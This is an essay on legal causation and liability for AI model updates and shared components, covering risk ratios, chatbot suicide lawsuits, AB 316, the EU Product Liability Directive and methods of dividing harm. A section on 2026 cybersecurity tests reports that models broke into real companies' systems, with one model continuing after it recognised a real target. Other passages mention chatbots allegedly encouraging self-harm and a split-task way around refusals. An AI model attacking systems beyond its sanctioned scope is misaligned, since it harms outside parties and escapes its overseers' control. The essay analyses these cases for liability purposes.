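Often nobody can tell whether a particular person would have been harmed without the release, and the only evidence is that the harm became more common. Suppose 4 in a million users suffer some injury in a year with the old version of a chatbot, and 6 in a million with the new one. The risk ratio (RR) is the new rate divided by the old one, or 1.5 here.

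Of every six people injured under the new version, four would have been injured anyway and two are extra. The probability that the update was necessary for any one of the six injuries is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or one third. In general,

probability that the update was necessary = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, which means a probability above one half. If 100 million people use the new version, 600 will be injured instead of 400. The update will have caused 200 of the 600 injuries, so the probability that it caused any particular one is one third. If all 600 people sue with only this evidence, they will all lose.

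| Old rate per million | New rate per million | RR | Probability for each claimant | Extra injuries among 100 million users | Claims that succeed on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 33% | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 400 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 60% | 600 | 1,000 |

The developer pays no damages unless the risk has more than doubled. Once it has, the developer pays for all the injuries, including the 400 in the last row that would have happened anyway. Some American courts have applied a doubling rule of this kind to claims about drugs and chemicals.

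The formula depends on several assumptions. The people who use the two versions must be equally likely to suffer the injury for other reasons. If the update came with an advertising campaign that attracted more people in a crisis, the rate could rise from 4 to 6 even though the new version was no more dangerous. The developer must also count injuries in the same way for both versions. And nothing known about the claimant can make the update a more or less likely cause of their injury than of the other injuries.

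The formula also assumes that the update never prevented an injury. This is doubtful for AI models, which tend to get worse at some tasks while improving on average. Suppose the update saved one of the four people per million who would have been injured before, and injured three others. The new rate is still 6 per million, but the update caused three of the six injuries, so the probability is one half. If the update saved all four and injured six different people, the probability is 1. If the other assumptions hold, one third is therefore the lowest possible probability, and the overall rates alone aren't enough to work out the true one.

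Chat records can give a better estimate for each person than the group average. Suppose 250 of the 600 injured people had received a kind of dangerous answer that the old version almost never gave, and that all 200 extra injuries were among them. For those 250, the probability that the update was necessary for their injury is 200 ÷ 250, or 80%, and for the other 350 it is zero. The 200 extra injuries now support 250 strong claims, although nobody could have proved a claim from the overall rates alone. Claimants in drug cases rarely have such a detailed record of how the product acted on them.

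Another solution is to pay each claimant in proportion to the probability that the update caused their injury. If the developer paid 600 claims at one third of their value, it would pay as much as for 200 full claims, which matches the harm it caused. But the 200 people the update injured would get only a third of their losses, and the other 400 would receive compensation for injuries it didn't cause. A regulator has an easier task, because it doesn't need to know who the 200 people are to order the company to withdraw the update.

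### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on the parents' behalf, claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards. OpenAI disputes responsibility, and the claims remain allegations.

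Part of the complaint concerns changes between versions. The Raines allege that OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse outright when users asked about self-harm, and that it replaced this rule on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI allegedly told the model instead to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines also allege that on February 12, 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

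TIME quotes both the 2022 refusal rule and the 2024 wording, which also said that the assistant must not encourage self-harm. The rules' effect is harder to establish than their wording, because a written rule describes how a developer wants a model to behave, and the model may not have followed either version reliably.

The complaint alleges that after the February change, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. If accurate, this fits the claim that the change made things worse, but it also fits an illness that was getting worse for other reasons. We can't separate these explanations from the record, because it covers only Adam and includes no one who kept using the old rules. The complaint places the first harmful conversations before February, so that change is unlikely to be the whole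 explanation. The May 2024 change came before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, so his history provides no before-and-after comparison for it.

To show that either change was a but-for cause, the family would need evidence that ChatGPT would have responded differently under the earlier rules, and that those responses would have prevented his death. They may not need to prove this about a particular update, because they are also suing over the design of the product as a whole.

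In November 2025, OpenAI told the court that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating from years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them secret.

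ChatGPT could have been a cause of his death even though he had earlier risk factors. Under the NESS test, a long-standing illness and a chatbot's replies can both be causes if they belong to the same sufficient set. The risk factors would count strongly against the family if they showed that he would probably have died at about the same time anyway. ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help is relevant to whether the product was defective, but a court would also have to consider the effect of its other replies.

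No trial has tested these arguments. In San Francisco Superior Court, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on February 3, 2026, that Raine be coordinated with 11 other cases under one judge (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Raines had opposed this. The order also paused the cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a trial judge took over. In July, Swift reported that there were about two dozen lawsuits and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On August 4, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

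The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that their eight original cases involved the same version of the same product. If that is right, the court can hear evidence once about how GPT-4o behaved and use it in every case. Whether that behaviour caused a death or injury still has to be decided person by person.

A single version of a model could be a cause of one death and not of another, so a court may have to consider causation separately for each. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions, and their estates sued OpenAI in different courts. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed both cases to continue in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused the mother's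 death was not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused the son's.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" matters for incremental releases because it extends the law to a company that only fine-tuned someone else's model. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

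The law doesn't change the causal tests. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. Suppose A.2, which can run code, deletes a customer's records while tidying a database. The developer can't defend itself by saying that A.2 decided to do this by itself. But the developer can still argue that a faulty backup system would have destroyed the records that night anyway, or that the customer told A.2 to delete anything old. OpenAI's main argument in Raine, that the death had other causes, is also the kind of argument AB 316 permits.

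### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European claimants will get more help with proof under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, whether or not they were careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. EU countries must have national laws in place by December 9, 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

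Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must sometimes presume the defect or the causal link. They must presume the causal link if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". They must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove them, for instance because the technology is complex, and shows that what they need to prove is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

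These rules could change the result in the example of 4 and 6 cases per million. A claimant with only the overall rates would struggle to use the presumption for difficult cases, because a probability of one third hardly makes a causal link likely. But if the claimant proves that the update had a defect, such as weakened refusals, and that injuries like theirs typically follow from it, the court would presume the link and the developer would have to rebut it. The developer might use the same rates to argue that two thirds of the injuries would have happened anyway. The directive doesn't specify how strong a rebuttal has to be, so national courts will have to decide whether this argument is enough.

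Under Article 7(3), a product isn't defective solely because a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). A European court applying Article 7(3) could not find GPT-4o defective for that reason alone. The rule also protects a developer whose update is slightly worse than its predecessor but still safe enough. A claimant can therefore use a comparison between versions to support a claim, but must also show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

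The directive has a rule for products that change after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update or substantial modification within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The developer of A.1 therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that Model A had been safe at launch. Releasing nothing also carries a legal risk, because the developer could be liable for leaving a known fault in Model A unrepaired.

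A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. A large enough increase in an existing risk can therefore meet the second condition.

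The modifying company can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product its modification didn't affect. A company that connects a browser to a model can do this if it can trace the fault to the model. Proving it is much harder after fine-tuning, which can change the weights that produce every answer. The company might then have to show that the unmodified model gives the same dangerous answer just as often.

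The start date may also cause disputes. If a developer launched a model in October 2026 and updates it in 2027, the old directive would seem to apply to the original product. A minor update probably wouldn't trigger the new rules, but a substantial modification might, since the new directive restarts the ten-year limit on claims when a substantially modified product goes back on the market.

### What evidence could compare two versions?

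A fair comparison needs both versions with the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings that users had at the time. Developers would have to keep these after retiring a model, along with a record of which version handled each conversation. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on February 13, 2026, the day after one user is thought to have died. Her parents allege that the model had given her a schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports OpenAI's reply that the model was no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations. Comparing GPT-4o with newer models could help show whether a safer design was possible. To find out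 whether GPT-4o increased the danger when it was released, an expert would have to test it against the model it replaced.

If both versions were preserved, the expert could replay the conversation up to the critical request and have each version answer it many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same text. Suppose A.1 gives a dangerous answer in 60 of 100 attempts and Model A in 5. The risk ratio is 12, so under the earlier assumptions there is about a 92% chance that the change of version was necessary for the dangerous answer. The expert would still need other evidence, perhaps from doctors or family members, that the answer led to the injury.

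A replay that starts at the critical request is also biased, because the newer version has already shaped the conversation by then. With the older version, the conversation might never have reached that request. The expert could start from the user's first message instead, but the real user would have replied differently to different answers. A simulated user can only roughly reproduce those replies, especially over months of conversation.

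A developer can get better evidence about groups by giving the new version to a random half of its users and leaving the others on the old one. But when injuries are rare, the groups must be very large. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need about 20 million users on each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise in injuries from 4 to 6 per million users. Only the developers of the largest services have that many, and even they may never learn what happened to a user after the conversation ended. Detecting a change in more common warning signs, such as dangerous answers to people in distress, takes far fewer users, but someone then has to establish how often those signs lead to injury.

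If an update combines several changes, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did, the comparison has to include versions with only some of the changes. With three changes, there are eight combinations, including the old version and the full update.

Most of this evidence belongs to the developer. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives developers a reason to keep old versions working, although the directive does not expressly require them to preserve withdrawn models.

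## Who is responsible when components are shared?

Comparing two versions of a model is hard even when one developer controls both. It is harder when the product that injures someone combines parts from several companies, as it often does, because any of them may have changed its part since the last review.

An invented pharmacy chain, for example, offers its customers an app that answers questions about their medicines.

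| Part | Supplier | What the supplier can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer of A.1 | Its own tests, and users' requests only if it also runs the model |
| Fine-tuned version | A health software company, which trains A.1 on pharmacists' answers | Its training data and every training run |
| Hosting | A cloud company, which runs the model on its computers | Traffic and outages, but often not the content |
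| Tools | A publisher, whose database of doses the model consults | Queries to the database |
| Application | The pharmacy chain, which writes the system prompt and sets the filters | Conversations and complaints |
| Evaluation | A contractor, which tests the app before launch | The version it received, for as long as the test lasted |

The whole industry is far more complex than this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 large model providers and uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace who supplies whom with models, data, chips, money and staff, identifying about 9,700 organisations. An organisation is "upstream" of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is "downstream". The same company can be both, as when a pharmacy uses a developer's model and its conversations go back to the developer as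 training data. The map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large developers, so an investigator couldn't rely on it to list every part of a particular product.

### No one sees the whole system

Philosophers and lawyers have long discussed the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for something many people helped to produce. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI makes this problem worse because the contributors are now different organisations, each of which controls the part it provides. Typically no company controls the whole chain. A company may know little about others even one or two steps away, which Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon".

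The chain can also change from one use to the next. If a program detects a face in a video, it might send the picture to a second company for identification and then alert a third. If it detects no face, neither company takes part. The full list of participants may be clear only after the system produces its result.

In the pharmacy example, suppose the publisher starts listing doses per day instead of per tablet and announces the change in its technical notes. The health software company trained the model on the old format. The contractor tested the app before the change, and the pharmacy's filter blocks only doses above a fixed limit. A customer who should take 200 mg three times a day asks about her medicine. The database now lists 600 mg, so the app tells her to take 600 mg three times a day. She gets three times the right dose, yet every supplier can show that its part worked as documented.

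*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why nobody may warn the final user of such a risk. A supplier may withhold what it knows, probably for commercial confidentiality, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from how the parts interact, and appear only once somebody uses the finished system. The pharmacy's overdose results from an interaction of this kind, as does the hospital case in CERRE's paper, where one vendor's planned update disturbs another vendor's alarm system. Models that reviewers have judged safe individually can also be harmful together, for instance when an attacker splits a task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't.

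After an accident, an investigator can accurately replay the customer's conversation only if every supplier has saved the version of its component that was in use that day. If only the pharmacy has done so, a replay with the current database might produce a different answer and lead the investigator to blame the wrong supplier.

### One component serves many uses

Suppliers sell the same general-purpose model to customers with very different needs. One company, for example, used Amazon's facial recognition service to build software for supervising university exams. Cobbe and colleagues note that cloud AI providers usually make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do, and give smaller customers a standard contract.

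Whether a component is good enough depends on what people use it for. Suppose A.1 misreads a number in one answer out of 1,000. A travel agency might fix the mistakes with an apology and a refund. If the pharmacy's app answers 50,000 dosing questions a month, the same error rate produces 50 wrong doses. The developer can say that A.1 was accurate enough for general use, and the pharmacy can say that A.1 made the mistakes. Both statements are true, but they don't settle who should have checked whether the error rate was acceptable for medicine.

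When a company builds on another developer's model, each may assume that the other did the testing. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* cites research by Widder and Nafus, who found that engineers treat the component they build as a module and see its later uses as someone else's responsibility. Dividing the work this way makes sense, since the developer of a general model can't study every business that might use it. But it works only if the downstream company knows what the developer tested and what it didn't.

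Smaller customers often can't insist on this information. A provider with thousands of customers depends very little on any one of them, even though a customer's whole product may depend on the provider. The pharmacy is closest to the patients and best placed to recognise a dangerous dose, but it has little power to make the developer of A.1 explain how the latest update changed the way the model handles numbers.

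### One fault can harm many deployments

When many products share a component, a single fault in it can affect all of them. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some demographic groups, every application that uses it inherits the problem. The companies that built those applications may not notice until their software behaves unexpectedly.

Sharing a component doesn't necessarily raise the average number of failures, but it makes them happen at the same time. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a model with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the models are independent, about one hospital a year has a fault, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one hospital a year, but all of them fail together about once a century. Each hospital's own risk is 1% a year in both cases, so a hospital that assesses only its own risk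 will miss the difference.

Shared components also weaken backups. If the pharmacy checks A.1's answers with a second product that also runs on A.1, both may make the same mistake. Buying the second product from a different developer helps less than one might expect. Goel and colleagues found, using their CAPA measure of similarity, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

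Sharing has an advantage when the provider runs the model itself, because it can repair a fault for every customer at once. This doesn't work for open models, whose weights other people have downloaded. People fine-tune an open model, merge it with others or compress it, then publish the result for others to build on. After several rounds, a model may have many ancestors from different publishers. A fault in the first one can persist in its descendants, or later training may remove it or make it harder to notice. The original developer can correct its own release, but everyone who built on the old weights has to repeat their work on the new ones to get the fix.

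The documentation for these models gives the next user little help. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* surveyed 300 of the most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. Only three had documentation with results from more than one training run, and none had documentation showing how often a run failed. This matters because customers who order fine-tuning from the same service usually share a training procedure rather than a finished model, and the results vary by chance. In the study's experiments, one procedure usually produced a model that scored about 0.97, but roughly one run in five fell below the required standard.

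A service that used this procedure for 50 customers would deliver about ten bad models. The service could notice the pattern because it sees every run, but each customer sees only one model and may assume it is typical. The study concludes that the risk of a failed run "has no owner" because nobody records how often retraining fails.

### Dividing a harm of 12 units

Even with complete evidence, it isn't obvious how to divide a harm among the companies that contributed to it. Suppose criminals use AI to carry out a fraud that costs its victims €12 million. The fraud needs a base model, B, a fine-tuned version, F, whose developer has trained away B's refusals, and a platform to run F on. Two platforms, P and Q, host F, and either could have handled the whole fraud.

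One method applies the but-for test to each party, removing it and measuring how much harm disappears. The fraud needs both B and F, so each has a figure of 12. Without P, the criminals do everything on Q, and vice versa, so P and Q each have a figure of 0. The four figures add up to 24, twice the actual harm. The platforms are assigned none of it, although the fraud could not have happened if both had refused to host the model.

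The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids double counting. It imagines the parties joining one at a time and records how much the harm rises when each one joins. Because this depends on the order, the method takes the average over every possible order:

share of a party = average over all orders of (harm just after it joins − harm just before it joins)

Four parties can join in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. In each order, the harm stays at 0 until B, F and at least one platform have joined, then jumps to 12. The party whose arrival causes the jump gets all 12 units for that order.

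P completes the group only if B and F come before it and Q comes after. That happens in two of the 24 orders, B-F-P-Q and F-B-P-Q, so P's share is 12 × 2 ÷ 24 = 1. Q's share is also 1. In the other 20 orders, B or F completes the group. Their roles are interchangeable, so each completes it in ten orders, and each one's share is 12 × 10 ÷ 24 = 5.

| Party | Harm avoided by removing it alone | Orders in which it completes the group | Shapley value |
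|---|---|---|---|
| B, base model | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| F, fine-tuned version | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| P, platform | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Q, platform | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 12 |

The shares always add up to the total harm. Parties with the same role get the same share, and a party that doesn't change the harm in any combination of parties gets a share of zero. These conditions are reasonable for dividing a bill, but a party's share is not evidence that it did anything wrong.

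The calculation does not account for how anyone behaved. P and Q both get 1, even if P had no way of knowing about the fraud and Q ignored ten warnings from the police. The developer of B may have carefully trained its model to refuse criminal requests, but it gets as much as the company that deliberately removed the refusals.

The shares also depend on which parties the calculation includes. The fraud needed criminals, so we could add them as a fifth party. B, F and the criminals would then get 3.6 each, and the platforms 0.6 each, but these equal shares don't mean that the developer of B is as guilty as the people who committed the fraud. Without the criminals in the calculation, if Q had never existed, B, F and P would get 4 each. P's share would be four times as large, although P had done nothing differently.

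Finally, the method requires a figure for the harm in every combination of parties, including many that never existed. These figures are certain in the invented fraud, but for a real accident an expert would have to estimate what the pharmacy's app would have told the customer with another base model, another database, or both.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. The Shapley value measures only contribution. A court that considered all four might blame F for most of the fraud and Q for much of the rest.

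### Joint and several liability

When several companies are liable for the same harm, courts can apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of them. That company can then ask the others to contribute. The victim doesn't have to work out which company did what in the supply chain, or sue one that has no money.

Suppose a jury in the fraud case assigns 20% of the fault to B, 60% to F, 5% to P and 15% to Q. The victims can collect the whole €12 million from B's developer, which can try to recover €7.2 million from F, €0.6 million from P and €1.8 million from Q. If F is bankrupt and the law doesn't spread its share among the others, B's developer pays €9.6 million even though B was assigned only 20% of the fault. If each company had to pay only its own share, the victims would go without F's €7.2 million.

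The rule gives wealthy companies a reason to be careful about whom they supply, but it may also discourage them from supplying small firms at all, so laws often limit the rule. In California, with some exceptions, a defendant pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering, but joint liability still covers medical bills and other economic losses. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows joint and several liability among manufacturers, including the makers of defective components. But a small software company can agree with the manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it.

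*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls it doctrinally incoherent to hold one company wholly responsible when several contributed. Joint and several liability partly answers this objection because, although one company may have to pay the victim in full, the companies can still divide the cost among themselves according to fault.

European data protection law takes a narrower approach. Cobbe and colleagues report that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, several organisations can share legal responsibility for a chain of data processing, even if some never see the data. But an organisation is not usually responsible for stages before or after those it influences. This is fairer to a company with a small role, though it makes it harder to assign responsibility for harm caused by two stages interacting.

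### Market-share liability

A victim sometimes knows what kind of product caused an injury but not which company made it. The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell alleged that she developed tumours because her mother took DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, often to an identical formula, and by the time daughters of women who took it fell ill, few could prove which company had made their mothers' pills.

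The court held that if a claimant sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each company would be liable in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills in question. The court later clarified that a company pays only its own share, even if other manufacturers have gone out of business.

The closest parallel in AI would be an open model that several hosts offer in identical form. Suppose three hosts account for 50%, 30% and 20% of its use, and a victim can prove that a fraudster used the model but not which host ran it. If she sued only the first two for a loss of €1 million, they would pay €500,000 and €300,000, and she would not recover the remaining €200,000.

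The parallel with DES fails if the hosts add different filters, because their services are no longer equally dangerous. Models from different developers are even less alike. Most AI services also keep records that can identify the model, unlike pharmacies in the 1950s. American courts have rarely extended market-share liability beyond DES, so an AI claimant may not be able to rely on it. The rule also doesn't help a claimant who can't prove that this type of product caused the injury, which was the difficulty in the example of 4 and 6 injuries per million users.

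### Component suppliers and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Under the usual American rule, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes harm. The supplier of a sound component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. A company that makes good screws doesn't have to inspect every machine that contains them, but it can be liable for a dangerous machine that it helped to design.

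Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the app. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Character.AI began inside Google before becoming a separate company. Google later licensed Character.AI's technology, hired key engineers and provided it with cloud services.

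In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against Google as a component manufacturer of Character Technologies' app to proceed. Google had argued that the complaint did not allege that the app contained any proprietary Google parts, or that Google had substantially participated in integrating them. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge relied on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had given Character Technologies access to technical infrastructure needed to run it.

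At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what Google had done. Google rejected the allegations. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's statement that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it".

In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app had caused Sewell's death. The trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but later claimants can still cite it against companies that supply both technology and close technical help. It would help them much less against a developer that only sells access to a general model on standard terms, unless the model itself is defective.

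### Article 25 of the EU's AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act assigns duties along the supply chain of high-risk systems before anyone is hurt, whereas compensation rules apply afterwards. Article 25 is separate from the one-third compute criterion, which applies to modified general-purpose models.

Article 25(1) makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. If the change results from a modification or a new purpose, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give the new one the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

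Article 25(4) requires companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and assistance they will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

These duties directly address limited visibility, but CERRE finds several gaps. Nobody has specified how much information or access the original provider must give, or how to protect its trade secrets. A company that modifies another company's system does not appear to have a duty to tell the original provider, so that provider may not know there is anyone it should help. Providers that serve many customers through an online interface may also be unable to monitor how every customer uses the system.

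CERRE also finds it unclear what a developer gains by banning high-risk uses. The ban removes the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2), but Article 25(4) has no matching exemption for component suppliers, so the developer might still have to help a customer that builds the system into a high-risk product. CERRE doubts that the rule about changes of purpose suits AI agents, since the rule assumes that a person or company decides on the new purpose.

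### Four developers and one contractor in 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but an error left the test environment connected to the internet, and some of them attacked real ones. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

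The three companies described their responsibility differently. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said that either side could have taken steps to prevent the incidents or make them less likely (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to a misconfigured testing environment and said it would review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and other conditions with outside testers. Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (2026).

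Google was the last to confirm its involvement, on September 18. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini had stopped in all three of its cases and that the breaches showed the importance of training models to act responsibly (The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Google also said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

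In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular admitted that its engineers had mistakenly given a fictional target a name that matched a real website. It argued that the breaches showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, put more emphasis on the models' behavior, saying that they had compounded Irregular's error by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models*.

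The evidence supports shared responsibility better than either explanation alone. Without the internet connection, the models could not have reached the real companies. But Anthropic reports that its oldest model in the incidents continued its attack after recognising that a target was real, while its newest one stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, and the models were working on different tasks. Still, the contractor's error can't explain why one model carried on after recognising a real target, and the developer is responsible for that behaviour.

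The breaches were also hard for any one company to detect. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the internet access. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Anthropic's search therefore helped uncover a fault that also affected its competitors.

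The public took longer to learn that the cases were connected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the four announcements looked like separate failures by different models, although much of the problem was at one supplier. Anyone estimating how often developers lose control of their models would be wrong to count them as four independent events.

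Irregular went further and said that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", because the activity came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which three different scenarios led to breaches of three organisations. The Record noted that Irregular had not given a total number of incidents. A shared cause is a good reason to count one fault, but each company whose systems a model entered was harmed separately.

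*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on August 7 that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered. The usual rules for supply chains fit these cases badly because Irregular supplied a test, not a component of a product. The developers' records can also identify the models, so nobody needs to divide the harm by market share. An injured company would more likely have to show that the developer, the contractor or both were careless, for example by failing to check the internet connection or monitor the tests. If a court found both liable under a joint and several rule, the injured company could collect from either, and the two could then argue about their shares.

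## How can many small gains be reviewed together?

A series of updates can cause a harm that nobody could attribute to any one of them. In the chatbot example, an update raised injuries from 4 to 6 per million users, and the probability that it caused any particular injury was one third. Suppose the developer releases a second update, and injuries then rise to 9 per million.

| Change | Injuries per million | Risk ratio | Probability that the change was necessary for a given injury |
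|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 4 to 6 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Second update | 6 to 9 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Both updates | 4 to 9 | 2.25 | 5/9 |

Of every nine people now injured, four would also have been injured with the original version and five would not. The chance that the series caused any given injury is therefore more than half, although the chance that either release alone caused it is not.

The two updates' separate shares of the injuries add up to two thirds, more than their combined share of five ninths, because some injuries may need both updates and so are counted twice. If the second update multiplies any injury rate by 1.5, releasing it without the first would have produced 6 injuries per million. Withdrawing either update would then prevent three of the nine injuries per million, and withdrawing both would prevent five.

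Among 100 million users, the two updates together account for 500 of the 900 injuries. A claimant who relied only on the overall rates would lose a case about either update alone but could win one about both together. If one developer made both, she can sue over the product as a whole, as the Raines do. If the developer made the first and a company that fine-tuned the model made the second, each can correctly argue that its own change probably didn't cause her injury.

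The gap is wider when the steps are smaller. If every update raises the rate by 10%, the probability that a given update was necessary is only about 9%, but after eight updates the rate has more than doubled. Comparing the latest version with the original gives the strongest case, but it is also the hardest comparison to make fairly, because over eight updates the developer may attract different users, doctors may change how they record injuries, and the original version may no longer run.

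### Contributions too small to notice

The philosopher Joel Feinberg called harms of this kind accumulative. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he discussed air pollution, where one car or factory does no damage by itself but many together make the air dangerous. Banning every act that adds to the total would stop most traffic and industry, but allowing every act that is harmless by itself would leave people breathing dangerous air. Feinberg proposed that a public authority decide how much pollution to allow and allot shares of it. A polluter then does wrong by exceeding its share, even if the excess hurts nobody.

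Derek Parfit described a purer case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a dial a thousand times until the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns all thousand dials by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

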